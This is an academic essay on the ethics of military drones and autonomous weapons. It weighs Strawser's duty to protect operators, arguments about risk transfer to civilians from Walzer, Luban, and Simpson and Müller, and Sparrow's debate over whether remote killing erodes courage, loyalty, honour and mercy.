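Strawser first considers the objection that drones will lead to autonomous weapons, which are morally impermissible. He agrees that autonomous weapons are impermissible but sees no proof that drones must lead to them, and he recommends that Western countries keep developing drones while banning autonomous weapons. According to the 2024 review, he defends only weapons with a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". If so, he allows weapons that a human only supervises, which Directive 3000.09 counts as autonomous.

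Strawser's own principle also seems to favor autonomous weapons, because a weapon that needs no pilot exposes no pilot to danger. He replies that the "principled objections" to such weapons are strong enough to outweigh the principle.

Strawser can consistently exclude autonomous weapons from this duty, because his principle already rules out unjust means. If it is unjust to let a machine choose whom to kill, protecting the operator does not make it permissible, just as a commander may not poison a city's water to protect his pilots. But the exclusion depends entirely on the objections to delegating the decision to fire, which Strawser and his colleagues later developed in a paper on acting for the right reasons. If those objections fail, the duty extends to autonomous weapons as well.

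The more danger the operator still faces, the stronger the objections to autonomy have to be. A drone pilot in Nevada is about as safe as anyone can be in war, so autonomy would save that pilot from almost nothing, and even a modest objection would be enough to outweigh the benefit. A Ukrainian pilot in a cellar near the front has much more to gain from a drone that she can launch and leave. If the enemy jams the link, remote control may be impossible, and commanders may have to choose between an autonomous weapon and a person in a cockpit or trench. Strawser is right that drones do not have to lead to autonomous weapons, but in these conditions his principle gives commanders a moral reason to use them. To resist that conclusion, he would have to say that soldiers should sometimes die so that a machine does not choose a target. This may be correct, but it needs a far stronger objection to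 autonomy than the Nevada case does.

### Risks other than death

In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Erich Riesen complains that Strawser "unfairly stacks the deck" by counting only lethal risk. He proposes an extended principle that a state should avoid exposing its soldiers to unnecessary moral, psychological or lethal risk. Psychological risk includes depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and feelings of guilt, which can affect drone pilots who are in no physical danger. Moral risk is the risk of actually being to blame for a wrongful killing.

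Riesen argues that autonomous weapons would reduce all of these, so a state should use them once they follow the laws of war as well as human-operated weapons do on average. Fewer people would make decisions about killing, so fewer would suffer from having made them. Blame for mistakes would move from young soldiers to senior commanders, manufacturers, governments and the bodies that set safety standards. Riesen concludes only that states should continue research and development, and that anyone who wants a ban must give reasons that outweigh these benefits.

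Riesen supports the idea of moral risk with a thought experiment. The United States is deciding whether to bomb a house containing three terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander decides, or a panel of eleven people (four military ethicists, three civilians and four commanders) votes. Even if the panel is no more likely than the commander to be right, Riesen prefers it because it spreads the blame if the decision is wrong. He thinks the badness of being culpable grows faster than the amount of culpability, much as one person suffering 100 units of pain is worse than 100 people suffering one unit each. If the badness grew with the square of the culpability, for example, one person with 11 units of blame would have a badness of 121, while eleven people with one unit each would have a total of 11.

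The arithmetic depends on the doubtful assumption that people who share blame each bear only a fraction of it. If eleven people agree to murder a neighbour and carry it out together, each of them is fully guilty of murder. Moral risk also differs from the other two kinds because soldiers can often avoid it by refusing to do what is wrong. Riesen accepts that spreading responsibility might make drone pilots less careful, but replies that it would not change how a machine behaves. It could still change how engineers test the machine and how commanders decide where to send it.

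His case is stronger for psychological harm, since a soldier can be badly hurt by doing something justified. If a machine would do the job equally well and nobody would have nightmares afterwards, that is a reason to use it. But this only strengthens one side of the argument. Strawser already agreed that his principle gives some reason to use autonomous weapons, and thought other reasons defeated it.

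### Can a machine afford to spare people?

Soldiers often shoot to kill because giving an enemy a chance could get them killed. A machine has no life to lose, so it can wait, move closer or try a nonlethal weapon first. Riesen counts this as another advantage of autonomous weapons, but Nathan Gabriel Wood uses it to argue against building them to kill. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, he grants nearly everything that supporters of lethal autonomous weapons say about them, then reasons as follows.

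1. These weapons will aim better and process information faster than soldiers, and they can take more risks because losing one is not a death.
2. To win, an army needs to put enemy soldiers out of action, which does not require killing them.
3. It is wrong to kill people when disabling them would work as well.
4. A machine this capable could usually disable people, by shooting them in the leg for example, or capture them.
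5. Armies should therefore not design such machines to kill.

Wood thinks the law supports the same conclusion. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering" and requires states to review new weapons before using them. Because an autonomous weapon is a weapon and not a soldier, he argues, a state must show that making it lethal brings a military advantage. This is the weaker part of his case. The older treaties he cites banned exploding and expanding bullets, which make wounds worse wherever they hit. An ordinary rifle is lawful even though soldiers aim it at people's chests, and it is not obvious that the rule changes when software aims the weapon.

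The moral argument doesn't depend on that reading of the law, but it does require step 4 to be true. Aircraft cannot arrest anyone, and a Hellfire missile cannot be used to wound someone without a high risk of killing them. Wood suggests small drones with light guns, adding that a Hellfire costs about $117,000 and a bullet costs cents. But a small drone may not be able to reach a rocket truck far behind enemy lines, and a man shot in the knee can still press the launch button. Wood accepts that some people shot in this way would die, and that there would be no objection from necessity if lethal machines were more effective.

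Cases where comrades are in danger are harder for Wood. Suppose an enemy machine-gunner has pinned down a squad, and a robot on the squad's side has a clear shot. Although the robot's safety may not matter, the squad's does, and a wounded gunner might keep firing. The reason for killing him is to defend others, and it still applies when the robot's operator is somewhere safe. Wood's argument is therefore most convincing when only the machine is at risk, such as when a robot searches a building with no soldiers or civilians nearby.

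When killing may be necessary, Wood proposes that the machine refer the decision to a human. If nobody answers in time, it could still act, but only in ways not expected to kill anyone. Wood admits that some civilians or friendly soldiers might die as a result, but believes that nonlethal machines would cause far fewer deaths on average. He gives no figures. The communication link is also most likely to fail when the enemy is jamming it, and jamming is a main reason for wanting autonomy. He also says that people could give the machine blanket permission to use whatever force it determines to be appropriate. This concedes too much, because a machine that can select and kill people without further human intervention is a lethal autonomous weapon again.

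Much of Wood's argument applies equally to remotely operated weapons. Someone operating an armed ground robot from another country loses only the robot if the enemy destroys it, and so has less excuse for shooting first. Riesen says his version of the argument covers remotely controlled vehicles. The operator's safety weakens the case for killing, whether a person or a machine selects the target. In practice, though, armies might use better machines to justify more violence. Kerr and Szilagyi (2019), in *Asleep at the switch*, describe killer robots as a "force multiplier of military necessity".

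### Does safer killing make war easier to choose?

Governments that do not fear losing pilots may use force more often. Providence (2016), a magazine on religion and foreign policy, calls the risk to pilots a final check on the president's power to make war. McMahan (2012) writes in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control* that remote weapons especially attract leaders of democracies, whose citizens do not want to die, or have their children die, for aims that may not be worth it.

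The American campaign in Pakistan seems to fit this account only partly. *The New Way of War* (Gross, 2016) reports ten drone strikes there from 2004 to 2007, 36 in 2008, 54 in 2009 and 122 in 2010. The number then fell every year, to 27 in 2013, although flying a drone had become no more dangerous. The pilots' safety helped make the campaign possible, but other factors must have determined the number of strikes.

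Strawser accepts that drones could make unjust wars more likely, but replies that nobody can predict this well enough to justify deliberately exposing pilots to needless danger. *The Morality of Killing* (2012), a blog post, accuses him of changing the subject from whether a country will fight more wars to what it owes its soldiers, and of assuming that the country would carry out the same missions whatever technology it had. The criticism is fair, since the duty concerns how to carry out a given mission. But the principle also requires a means that does not make the world worse, so Strawser cannot treat future wars as irrelevant. His reply therefore depends on the uncertainty of the prediction, which better evidence could remove.

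Wood rejects the objection more completely. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War* (2022), drawing on work by Maciej Zając, he notes that the United States could conquer Barbados or the Bahamas without losing anyone but does not try. Political, economic and moral considerations are enough to prevent it. Russia, by contrast, has continued its war in Ukraine despite enormous losses. Body armour and field hospitals also make war less deadly for the side that has them, and nobody proposes to get rid of them.

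Wood adds that some wars are worth fighting. After nineteen American servicemen died in Somalia, the United States was unwilling to intervene in Rwanda the following year, when a genocide killed at least 500,000 people in about 100 days. Bill Clinton, then president, later said that intervention could have saved about 300,000 of them. Statman similarly thinks that weapons that put soldiers at less risk would make humanitarian wars easier to justify to those who have to fight them.

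The Rwandan example is powerful, but it counts against Wood's claim that the fear of casualties makes little difference. If nineteen deaths could stop a government from attempting a rescue, the same fear presumably prevents some foolish wars too. Wood expects the additional wars to be almost exclusively humanitarian, which seems optimistic given the leaders McMahan describes, who want to fight for aims that their citizens may not think worth dying for. The comparison with body armour is also limited, because armour saves some soldiers, whereas a campaign fought only with drones may put so few at risk that voters stop paying attention.

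None of this gives the commander facing the rocket truck a reason to send the jet. She cannot justify risking her pilot's life in the hope that a death will make her government more cautious next year, because that would make the pilot a hostage for the government's good behaviour. The objection has more force against a legislature deciding whether to buy a fleet of drones, since the legislature should consider all the attacks the fleet would make tempting. But it could also buy the drones and require a vote before the president uses them, which would restrain their use without endangering pilots.

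Olsthoorn considers it somewhat artificial to separate what a drone is from how people use it, because its ability to kill without risk leads to ethically questionable operations. That is a good reason to consider a drone's likely uses before buying it, but it does not make every use wrong. Officials are still responsible for the attacks they order.

The objection also applies to both human-operated and autonomous weapons. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that such weapons will affect the risk of conflict whether they are under strict human control or highly autonomous, so long as they are critical to warfare and replace people on the battlefield. Banning autonomous weapons but not remotely operated ones would therefore do little to restore the check that Providence describes.

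## Who bears the danger when the operator does not?

The commander who had to stop the rocket truck could send a drone with a clear conscience, because the jet and the drone were equally dangerous to the other people on the road. Real choices are often harder. A pilot who flies high to avoid missiles may see the ground less clearly. A gunner who shells a house from a distance avoids the danger of entering it but does not find out who is inside. Risk transfer means making one's own soldiers safer in a way that puts others, usually civilians, in more danger. Protecting the operator in this way may be wrong because of its effect on bystanders, even if the enemy's soldiers have no complaint about it.

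### Walzer's double intention

The doctrine of double effect, the traditional rule on civilian deaths in war, allows soldiers to attack a military target knowing that civilians will die, provided they do not intend those deaths and the deaths are proportionate to the military gain. Michael Walzer has long thought this too lenient. His *Proportionality and Responsibility* (2020) describes a German tank factory in 1943 surrounded by workers' homes. Stopping the tanks is so important to the Allies that almost any number of deaths among the residents could pass as proportionate, and the bomber crews do not intend to kill any of them.

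In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer proposed a double intention instead. Soldiers must intend to hit only the target, and they must also intend to spare civilians, which means taking steps to reduce civilian deaths and "accepting costs" to themselves. His example was Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that civilians could come out, although any Germans inside could have come out shooting.

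In a 2009 version of the rule, Walzer wrote that attackers must protect civilians "as best they can—period", and Olsthoorn noticed that the clause about accepting costs had disappeared. The omission probably means little, since in 2020 Walzer again wrote that soldiers must "take care and take risks" to reduce the danger to civilians. He declined to say how much risk, except that it must not endanger the mission.

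Olsthoorn also asks what the soldier's risk is for. Walzer said that we look for a sign of commitment to saving civilians, which suggests that the danger matters as evidence of good intentions, and a drone pilot in Nevada could never supply that evidence. But Richards presumably gave his warning so that a family had time to get out, not to prove anything, and he had to put himself in danger to give it. If he could have lowered a loudspeaker into the cellar and waited out of range, the family would have been just as safe, and he would have had no reason to go to the door. On this reading, Walzer's rule still applies to the pilot in Nevada, but she may have to risk the aircraft by flying lower, or risk losing the target by waiting for the street to clear.

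### The air war over Kosovo

The term "risk transfer" comes from Martin Shaw's book *The New Western Way of War* (2005). As Olsthoorn summarises it, Western armies try to deliver firepower without losing their own people, which generally puts the local population in more danger. His example is the 1999 air war over Kosovo, when NATO kept its aircraft above 15,000 feet to protect them from Serbian air defences and lost no pilots to enemy fire. About 35 per cent of NATO's bombs and missiles were "smart", and the military ethicist Martin Cook commented that the bombing would have been even more precise from a lower altitude.

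Olsthoorn puts the number of civilian dead at about 500, while Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, puts it at more than a thousand and perhaps several thousand. The lower figure is better documented, because Human Rights Watch investigated the bombing incident by incident and in 2000 reported between 489 and 528 civilian deaths. Luban's figure is closer to what the Yugoslav government claimed.

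Neither figure measures how much risk NATO transferred, because we don't know how many civilians would have died if the pilots had flown lower. If 450 would have died, flying high led to about 50 more deaths, and if 200 would have, about 300 more. Crews dodging missiles at lower altitude might also have aimed worse. Walzer finds it easier to condemn an officer who changes a plan to move risk from soldiers to civilians than to require an officer whose plan already keeps soldiers safe to expose them to more risk. He admits that in practice there is usually no agreed starting plan, so the same decision fits both descriptions. Whether NATO's pilots shifted danger onto people on the ground or declined to take on extra danger for them depends on which altitude we treat as normal.

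### Whose lives come first?

In 2005 the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, a general who later ran Israel's military intelligence, published a ranking of whom an army should protect when it fights terrorists. Luban reports the order as follows:

1. civilians who are the state's own citizens or live in territory under its effective control;
2. the state's own soldiers;
3. other civilians who are not involved in the fighting.

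They argued that a soldier is a "citizen in uniform", and in Israel often a conscript, so the state owes him protection too. Under this ranking, soldiers must take risks to spare the first group but not the third.

Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit replied with four cases. In each, fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, capture an Israeli kibbutz, and the Israeli army has to retake it. The hostages are Israelis in the first case, American supporters of Israel in the second, Americans who came to protest against Israel in the third, and Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as human shields in the fourth. Margalit and Walzer think the soldiers must take the same risks in all four. Their guideline, as *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* (2014) quotes it, is to fight around the other side's civilians "with the same care as if your citizens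 were the noncombatants".

Kasher and Yadlin called the kibbutz example a straw man in letters that The New York Review of Books printed in June 2009. They argued that an army's duties depend on whether it controls the territory, not on the nationality of the people there. Since the kibbutz is in Israel, they said, the army would owe everyone there the care that police owe. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army does not control a place it has to fight its way into. They seem right, and if soldiers must take risks for the hostages in the kibbutz, it is hard to see why they need not do so on other battlefields.

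The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a cost. Kasher and Yadlin accepted Walzer's requirement but denied that costs had to include danger. They pointed out that Israel made more than 150,000 telephone calls during its 2008–09 Gaza operation to warn people living near its targets. Margalit and Walzer replied that some people always stay, because they are old or sick, are looking after someone who is, or have nowhere to go. An army that wants to spare them has to find out who is still there, which will probably put soldiers at risk.

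The best argument on Kasher and Yadlin's side came later, in their *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (2016), which imagines a soldier asking what justifies the risk the state is exposing him to. The state can tell him that he is defending his fellow citizens, but that does not explain why he should run an additional risk to spare the neighbours of the people he is fighting. Kasher and Yadlin deny wanting "zero risk" for soldiers, but they think Walzer's "some risk" is too vague for a commander to turn into orders. They also place the main responsibility on fighters who hide among civilians. Walzer agrees about that, but thinks the attacking soldiers keep some responsibility. If the enemy straps hostages to a tank and soldiers can disable the tank without killing the hostages, they should do so, even if it is slightly more dangerous.

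In reply to the soldier, Luban argues that protecting civilians from the enemy's violence is different from protecting them from one's own. An army has a special duty to defend its own people against the enemy, and it may take heroic risks to rescue them that it would not take for foreigners. But it has a duty to everyone to avoid killing innocent people by its own actions. A driver must be as careful abroad as at home, even though the pedestrians are not her compatriots. The state can therefore tell the soldier that he must accept some danger because his own grenade endangers the people in the cellar.

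### How much risk may soldiers pass on?

Luban makes the question more exact by comparing fighting at close quarters with fighting from a distance. He divides the extra risk distant fighting imposes on civilians by the risk it spares soldiers, and calls the result the risk transfer ratio.

Luban applies this to Richards with invented numbers. Suppose that a warning always saves any civilians in the cellar, and silence always kills or injures them. If there are Germans in the cellar, a warning gives Richards a 50 per cent chance of death or injury, so the ratio of the civilians' risk to his is 1 to 0.5, or 2:1. But if only one occupied cellar in ten has Germans in it, his risk from shouting falls to 5 per cent, and Luban puts the ratio at 20:1. Strictly, he should also reduce the civilians' risk to 0.9, because they are in only nine of the ten cellars, and the ratio is then 18:1. Even so,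 by staying silent Richards would avoid a small risk to himself and impose a very large one on civilians.

Luban argues that if all lives have equal worth, the ratio must never exceed one. He thinks military honour may require soldiers to accept more risk than that, as firefighters do, though a 50 per cent chance of injury is probably too much to ask whatever the ratio. He expects fighting from a distance to exceed the limit of one nearly always, because trained and armoured soldiers are much safer in a street battle than the residents are. Kasher and Yadlin dispute this, saying that the enemy is aiming at the soldiers and has laid mines for them, while civilians can usually leave or take cover.

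Governments sometimes add that the public will abandon a just war if too many soldiers die. Luban doubts that Bill Clinton would have intervened in Kosovo if doing so had required ground troops. But Luban refuses to count the risk of losing public support as a reason for accepting more civilian deaths, because an army would then be entitled to kill more foreign civilians if its country's voters were more timid.

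Luban assumes throughout that fighting from a distance is less discriminating. He says in a footnote that drones could change that if they had "science-fiction capabilities", but he doesn't pursue the possibility. A drone that can circle a house for hours may already be better at telling who lives there than a frightened squad at the door. If it is, using the drone makes both soldiers and civilians safer and doesn't transfer risk from one group to the other.

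### Fair and unfair ways to reduce risk

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, base their defence of autonomous weapons on this possibility. (This is Thomas Simpson, not the Robert Mark Simpson who wrote about super soldiers.) They set aside the worry that nobody would be responsible for a machine's killings and ask whether the weapons distribute risk fairly. They hold that a benefit to some people does not by itself justify a harm to others, so they do not assume that whatever saves the most lives is right.

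Simpson and Müller begin with the case against their own position. Country B sends machines to fight in country A, and the machines sometimes kill A's civilians by mistake. Those civilians never agreed to the risk, and the benefit seems to go entirely to B's soldiers, who stay at home. Simpson and Müller compare this to *The Wind in the Willows*, in which only Toad has a car and the other animals just bear the risk of being run over.

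Simpson and Müller extend an example from the philosopher James Lenman to find out when such a distribution is unfair. In the example, 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying from some hazard. Lenman compared policies E and F, and they added G and H.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
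| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

Policy F leads to nine fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people worse off than if the government had done nothing. Their risk rises from 2 in a million to 10 in a million so that other people can be safer. Lenman's Precaution Thesis rules this out. Under it, anyone who imposes a risk must take all reasonable precautions for the safety of each person affected, so that they could justify the policy to each one individually. The government could not justify F to the million people whose risk it raises.

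The benefits of G are also unequal, because half the population escapes the danger completely. But the risk to the other half falls too, from 2 in a million to 1 in a million. People in that half might envy the first group, but they have no reason to prefer that the government had done nothing. They could reasonably ask for H, which spreads the same ten expected deaths evenly. If H isn't available, objecting to G would mean keeping everyone in more danger for the sake of equality.

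Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons could work like policy G, with B's soldiers in the group that escapes danger and A's civilians in the group whose danger shrinks. They write r1 for the risk of wrongful death that A's civilians face from an all-human force, and r2 for the same risk from a force that includes autonomous weapons. The weapons must meet two conditions:

- r2 must be lower than r1;
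- r2 must be as low as is technologically feasible.

Simpson and Müller compare the civilians to villagers in a valley that often floods. A dam upstream creates a new danger, because it might burst. But if it is less likely to drown the villagers than the floods were, they are better off, and the danger's being new is no objection to the dam. The first condition also means that an army may not use these weapons to protect its soldiers at the expense of the enemy's civilians, so on this point Simpson and Müller agree with Walzer against Kasher and Yadlin.

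They quickly dismiss policy H as unavailable because the technology inevitably removes the danger from B's soldiers alone. This is not always so, since B could send a small team to watch the target and call off the machine if a family arrives. That would put some danger back on B's side and reduce it on A's. As worded, the second condition requires the best feasible technology but does not mention such a team. Walzer would ask whether the risk to the team was small and the number of civilians it could save was large, and sometimes he would be right to send it.

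Autonomous weapons could also lower the average risk to civilians while raising it for some of them. Suppose a million civilians each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of being killed by human soldiers, which means 100 expected deaths. Autonomous weapons cut this risk to 1 in 50,000 for nearly all of them, but the software tends to mistake tractors for armoured vehicles, so 10,000 farmers face a risk of 1 in 500. Expected deaths fall to about 40, and the average r2 is well below r1, but the farmers' risk is twenty times higher than before, which is another case of policy F. To satisfy Lenman's principle, r2 has to be lower than r1 for each identifiable group, and an army could fail that test with any weapon whose mistakes repeatedly harm the same people. Human gunners can also make such mistakes, for instance by treating every young man as a fighter.

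### The same test for drones

Simpson and Müller remark that remotely piloted weapons can redistribute risk in the same way as autonomous ones. People on the ground face whatever risk the weapon poses, whether a pilot or a machine selects the target, so a drone has to meet the same conditions as an autonomous weapon. The operator's safety is no objection to either weapon if both meet those conditions, and human control does not justify using the drone if both fail.

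This test can rank two particular weapons on a particular mission, but it does not separate human-operated weapons from autonomous ones as kinds. If a remote pilot with a clear picture would kill fewer bystanders than the software, the second condition favours the pilot, since her weapon is the safer technologically feasible one. The ranking could be reversed if jamming freezes her image while the machine's sensors still work. In 2015 Simpson and Müller expected machines to do well in places with few civilians, such as under water and in the air, and against tanks and artillery, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. Even if software reliably recognises such targets, that would be little evidence that r2 is below r1 in a crowded town.

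### Compared with what?

The dam helps the villagers only because the valley floods. If the valley had never flooded, the dam would only add to their danger. Similarly, r1 is the right baseline only if human soldiers would otherwise have carried out the attacks.

Olsthoorn's point that drones can strike where nobody would have sent a jet therefore counts against this baseline, and the lawyer Joshua Andresen supports it with details of the American campaigns in *Putting Lethal Force on the Table* (2016). He says that defenders of drones rely on an "interchangeability thesis", which treats a drone as one of several means a government could have used for the same killing. This lets them argue that a drone is more accurate than a cruise missile. But a Tomahawk cruise missile typically has a 1,000-pound warhead, against 20 pounds for the Hellfire that a drone fires, and using one on a house in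 a populated area would usually be illegal or politically impossible. Sending commandos would risk casualties and exposure. Andresen cites an official count of more than 450 drone strikes outside areas of active hostilities under President Obama, and finds it unimaginable that the government could have secretly carried out a similar number by other means.

How much this damages Simpson and Müller's argument depends on whether they count risk per attack or across all attacks. Suppose an air force with crewed jets would attack ten houses a year in a valley, killing two bystanders each time. With drones it kills only one bystander per attack, but because no pilot is in danger, it attacks thirty houses. Each attack kills half as many bystanders, but deaths per year rise from 20 to 30. Simpson and Müller define r1 and r2 as a civilian's risk from the whole force's operations, so their test gives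 the right result if we apply it to the whole year rather than to a single attack. Where the air force would never have sent a jet, r1 is zero, and no weapon that sometimes kills bystanders can pass the test. The people in the valley are then like the unlucky million under policy F, who face more danger so that others can be safer.

Simpson and Müller concede at the end of their paper that weapons like these may make governments too ready to fight. They treat this as a serious but separate objection, but it is not entirely separate, because the extra attacks determine r1. The same Reaper could fit policy G in a war that crewed aircraft would otherwise fight, and policy F in a country where crewed aircraft would never have been sent.

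A defender of the strikes has two replies. The first is that the villagers may already be in danger from the militants. If the strikes prevent more killings in the valley than they cause, the villagers benefit, as they do from the dam. This is possible, but someone would have to show it for the particular valley, and many strikes aim to protect people in other countries. The second reply is that an attack that makes some bystanders less safe can still be justified if it prevents a sufficiently grave harm elsewhere. Just war theory has always allowed this, but the defender is then relying on proportionality, which Walzer criticized as too loose, and can no longer claim that the new weapon is in the villagers' own interest.

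### Can anyone measure r2?

Simpson and Müller call it "a deep and difficult question" whether r2 is likely to be lower than r1. They cite the roboticist Ronald Arkin for the view that it will be and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey for the opposite view. The evidence has to come from comparing different wars, since the same war can't be fought twice with different weapons. Andresen reports that civilian death rates from drone strikes fall within the same range as those from NATO's crewed bombing of Kosovo, which is surprising if drones are much more precise. But NATO was bombing different targets in a different kind of war, and the uncertainty about how many civilians died in Kosovo is large enough by itself to change the result. The secrecy of the drone campaigns makes the comparison even harder.

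A single mistake is weak evidence that a weapon is unacceptably dangerous. Simpson and Müller compare this to mefloquine, a malaria drug that sometimes causes hallucinations. The acceptable rate might be one patient in a thousand, and only figures for many patients can show whether the drug exceeds it. Suppose the acceptable rate for a weapon is one civilian mistakenly attacked for every hundred combatants. Even if the weapon made no mistakes, it would need about 300 consecutive correct attacks before we could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below one in a hundred. (A weapon that errs exactly once in a hundred attacks has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 299 without an error.) This assumes that later attacks resemble the earlier ones, but an enemy who has learned how the software recognises a tank will try to make them different.

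Engineers can run many of these trials on a test range without killing anyone. Simpson and Müller want governments to require such testing and to license autonomous weapons only once they have passed, with international organisations overseeing states that cannot be trusted to do this. But even a well-run government has an interest in the result, because its own soldiers are safer if the weapon passes, while the people who will bear r2 live in another country and have no vote on the licence.

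## Does killing in safety change the person who does it?

In February 2013 Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, announced a Distinguished Warfare Medal that drone pilots could earn without going near a battlefield. It would have ranked above the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart, the medal for troops wounded or killed by the enemy. After an outcry, the Pentagon cancelled it that April. People could approve of drone strikes and still object to the medal if they thought honours of that rank belonged to those who risk their lives.

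In *War without virtue?* (2013), the philosopher Robert Sparrow makes a broader version of this complaint, arguing that remote fighting leaves little room for the traits that armies try to build in their soldiers. In the Aristotelian tradition, a virtue is a settled trait of character. A courageous person, for example, reliably faces danger for good reasons and in the right spirit. Such traits are useful to armies because every rule needs interpreting and soldiers under fire rarely have time to work through a complicated one, so training has to give them good habits.

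Sparrow thinks that pilots thousands of kilometres from the fighting have less need of four martial virtues (courage, loyalty, honour and mercy) and fewer chances to practise them. He doesn't conclude that using drones is wrong, and he treats autonomous weapons as a separate issue. If he is right, safety changes the fighter's character even though the same missile does the same thing to the person it hits.

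Andrew Rebera and Nathan Gabriel Wood reply to Sparrow in *Virtues and Rules in War* (2025). They use "Reconception" for the view that armies must revise their idea of the martial virtues as these technologies spread, and perhaps replace old virtues with new ones. They accept a weak form of this view but think Sparrow greatly exaggerates how much has to change.

### Courage without danger

People can show courage only when they have something to fear. A pilot in Nevada will not be hurt if her drone crashes, so in Sparrow's view she does not need physical courage and has no way to develop it. She might need moral courage, which means doing what is right even when it harms her reputation, career or peace of mind. But making decisions on which lives depend does not make someone a warrior, since surgeons, paramedics and pharmacists make them too.

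Jesse Kirkpatrick, a philosopher who defended drone pilots in 2015, answered that this idea of courage is too narrow because people can risk more than bodily injury. Drone pilots risk psychological harm, and they may have to endanger their careers by refusing an order.

In his reply, *Martial and moral courage in tele-operated warfare* (2015), Sparrow conceded that flying drones arguably takes significant courage now that its psychological risks are known, and that at least some pilots kill reluctantly and need moral courage to do it. He still denied that most of this courage is *martial*. Military chaplains and medics also risk psychological injury, and the enemy does not inflict the psychological injuries that drone pilots suffer. Moral courage matters most when a pilot refuses to kill, but a deserter who leaves the army on principle may be the bravest of all, and it would be odd to call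 that martial courage. Sparrow allowed one likely exception, for the pilot who kills fully aware of how serious killing is.

*Moralities of Drone Violence* (Enemark, 2023) describes a military drone unit's reported refusal to kill. In 2011 President Obama had decided that Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and suspected terrorist in Yemen, should be killed. According to a book by a retired Marine officer, members of the unit refused because they thought it illegal to kill an American without a trial. If the account is accurate, the unit's commander lost the post over the refusal, and the job went to the CIA.

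Kirkpatrick's final position was that drone pilots' violence is combat, so the courage it takes is martial. Sparrow says that it isn't combat, and Rebera and Wood call the result a deadlock. By this point Kirkpatrick and Sparrow are arguing largely about the word "combat". But Sparrow also has a practical worry that an army used to fighting without risk will lack physical courage when it needs it. He expects wars to go on needing troops who can occupy territory.

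Rebera and Wood doubt that armies ever taught only physical courage. They cite the psychologist Norman Dixon, who thought that most men fear disgrace more than death or injury. Olsthoorn's *Risks, Robots, and the Honorableness of the Military Profession* provides some evidence for this from an Israeli army study, in which well over 40 per cent of soldiers and officers said that the most frightening thing about battle was letting down their comrades, their unit or those who depended on them. Far fewer named death or the loss of a limb. A drone pilot covering a squad on the ground can have the same fear of letting it down.

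But this explains what helps soldiers overcome their fear of dying, and the pilot in Nevada has no such fear to overcome. She may care about the squad as much as its own members do, but Sparrow seems right that her job will not show whether she would leave a trench under fire. That is a reason to keep training infantry, and perhaps not to promote officers from drone units straight into commands that need physical courage, but it does not give the people she fires at grounds for complaint.

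### Loyalty, honour and mercy through a screen

Sparrow defines loyalty as a willingness to bear risks and make sacrifices. He argues that drone pilots work with their colleagues but don't share combat with them, and need nobody to protect them. Even when a drone saves a patrol at the last moment, its crew has given up very little. Rebera and Wood reply that armies have always taught loyalty to large and distant things, such as the regiment or the constitution, and that a pilot can be loyal to troops she will never meet. Sparrow had already agreed that pilots can be loyal to their service by working long hours or turning down better jobs, but said that a loyal civilian employee does the same.

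Losing some of the intense loyalty of a combat unit may have some benefit. Olsthoorn cites a 2006 survey by a US military mental health team in Iraq, in which only 40 per cent of marines, compared with 55 per cent of army soldiers, said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Olsthoorn thinks the marines' closer bonds probably explain the difference. In 1993 members of a Canadian airborne unit known for its group loyalty tortured and murdered a Somali teenager, and their comrades kept quiet about it. Sparrow himself says that drone pilots are better placed than a squad in the field to resist pressure to join in a crime.

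Honour is more complicated because it depends on an audience. A soldier with a sense of honour asks how he looks to people whose judgement he respects, including enemy soldiers and the civilians he fights among. A drone pilot in Nevada meets neither, so only her colleagues, who do the same work, can tell her whether she is behaving well. Sparrow also reports a widespread feeling that it is dishonourable to watch people on a screen and kill them when they cannot shoot back. He admits that this feeling is "remarkably hard to unpack", since war isn't a game and needn't be fair. He suspects it comes from a fear of what wars would be like if nobody needed courage to fight them, which is a worry about how often governments will fight.

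Rebera and Wood answer with the case of a routed army. Soldiers who are running away cannot return fire, but they can regroup and attack again, and there is no honour in letting them. The case shows that shooting someone who is helpless at that moment is not necessarily dishonourable. The argument is less effective against Sparrow's own example, because the routed soldiers could fight their pursuers before the rout and may do so again, whereas a man beneath a drone over Yemen could never have fought its pilot. He may be a danger to other people, which bears on whether anyone may kill him, but Sparrow was asking how the pilot should feel about doing it.

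Sparrow understands mercy as refraining, out of compassion, from killing someone whom one could justifiably kill. He sees two obstacles to mercy for drone pilots. First, many people take part in deciding on a strike, so the pilot may have little discretion. Second, compassion responds to a particular person in a particular place, which a video feed may fail to convey. He is tempted to claim that even a perfect picture would not be enough, but he does not defend this stronger claim. He worries that pilots may become callous if they watch terrified people die without standing in a close enough relation to them for mercy.

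Rebera and Wood first offer an opposing intuition, that people can feel compassion for victims of war or disease whom they will never see. They then describe a 2023 incident in which Ukrainian drones hunted Ruslan Anitin, a Russian conscript, up and down his trench. He came out, raised his hands and pleaded with the aircraft to spare him. The pilots suspected a trick but held off. Officers of Ukraine's 92nd Mechanized Brigade conferred and ordered them to take him prisoner, and a drone guided him to the Ukrainian lines. The pilot who had first made contact said, "I still felt sorry for him", although Anitin was an enemy who had killed Ukrainians.

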